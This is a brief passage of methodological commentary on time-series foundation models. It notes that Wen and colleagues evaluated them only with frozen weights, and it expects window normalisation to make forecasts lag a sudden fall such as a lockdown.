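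Wen and colleagues tested the foundation models only with frozen weights, so their results cannot show how much updating the models would have helped. One would also expect window normalisation to make forecasts react slowly to a sudden fall, as in the lockdown example.
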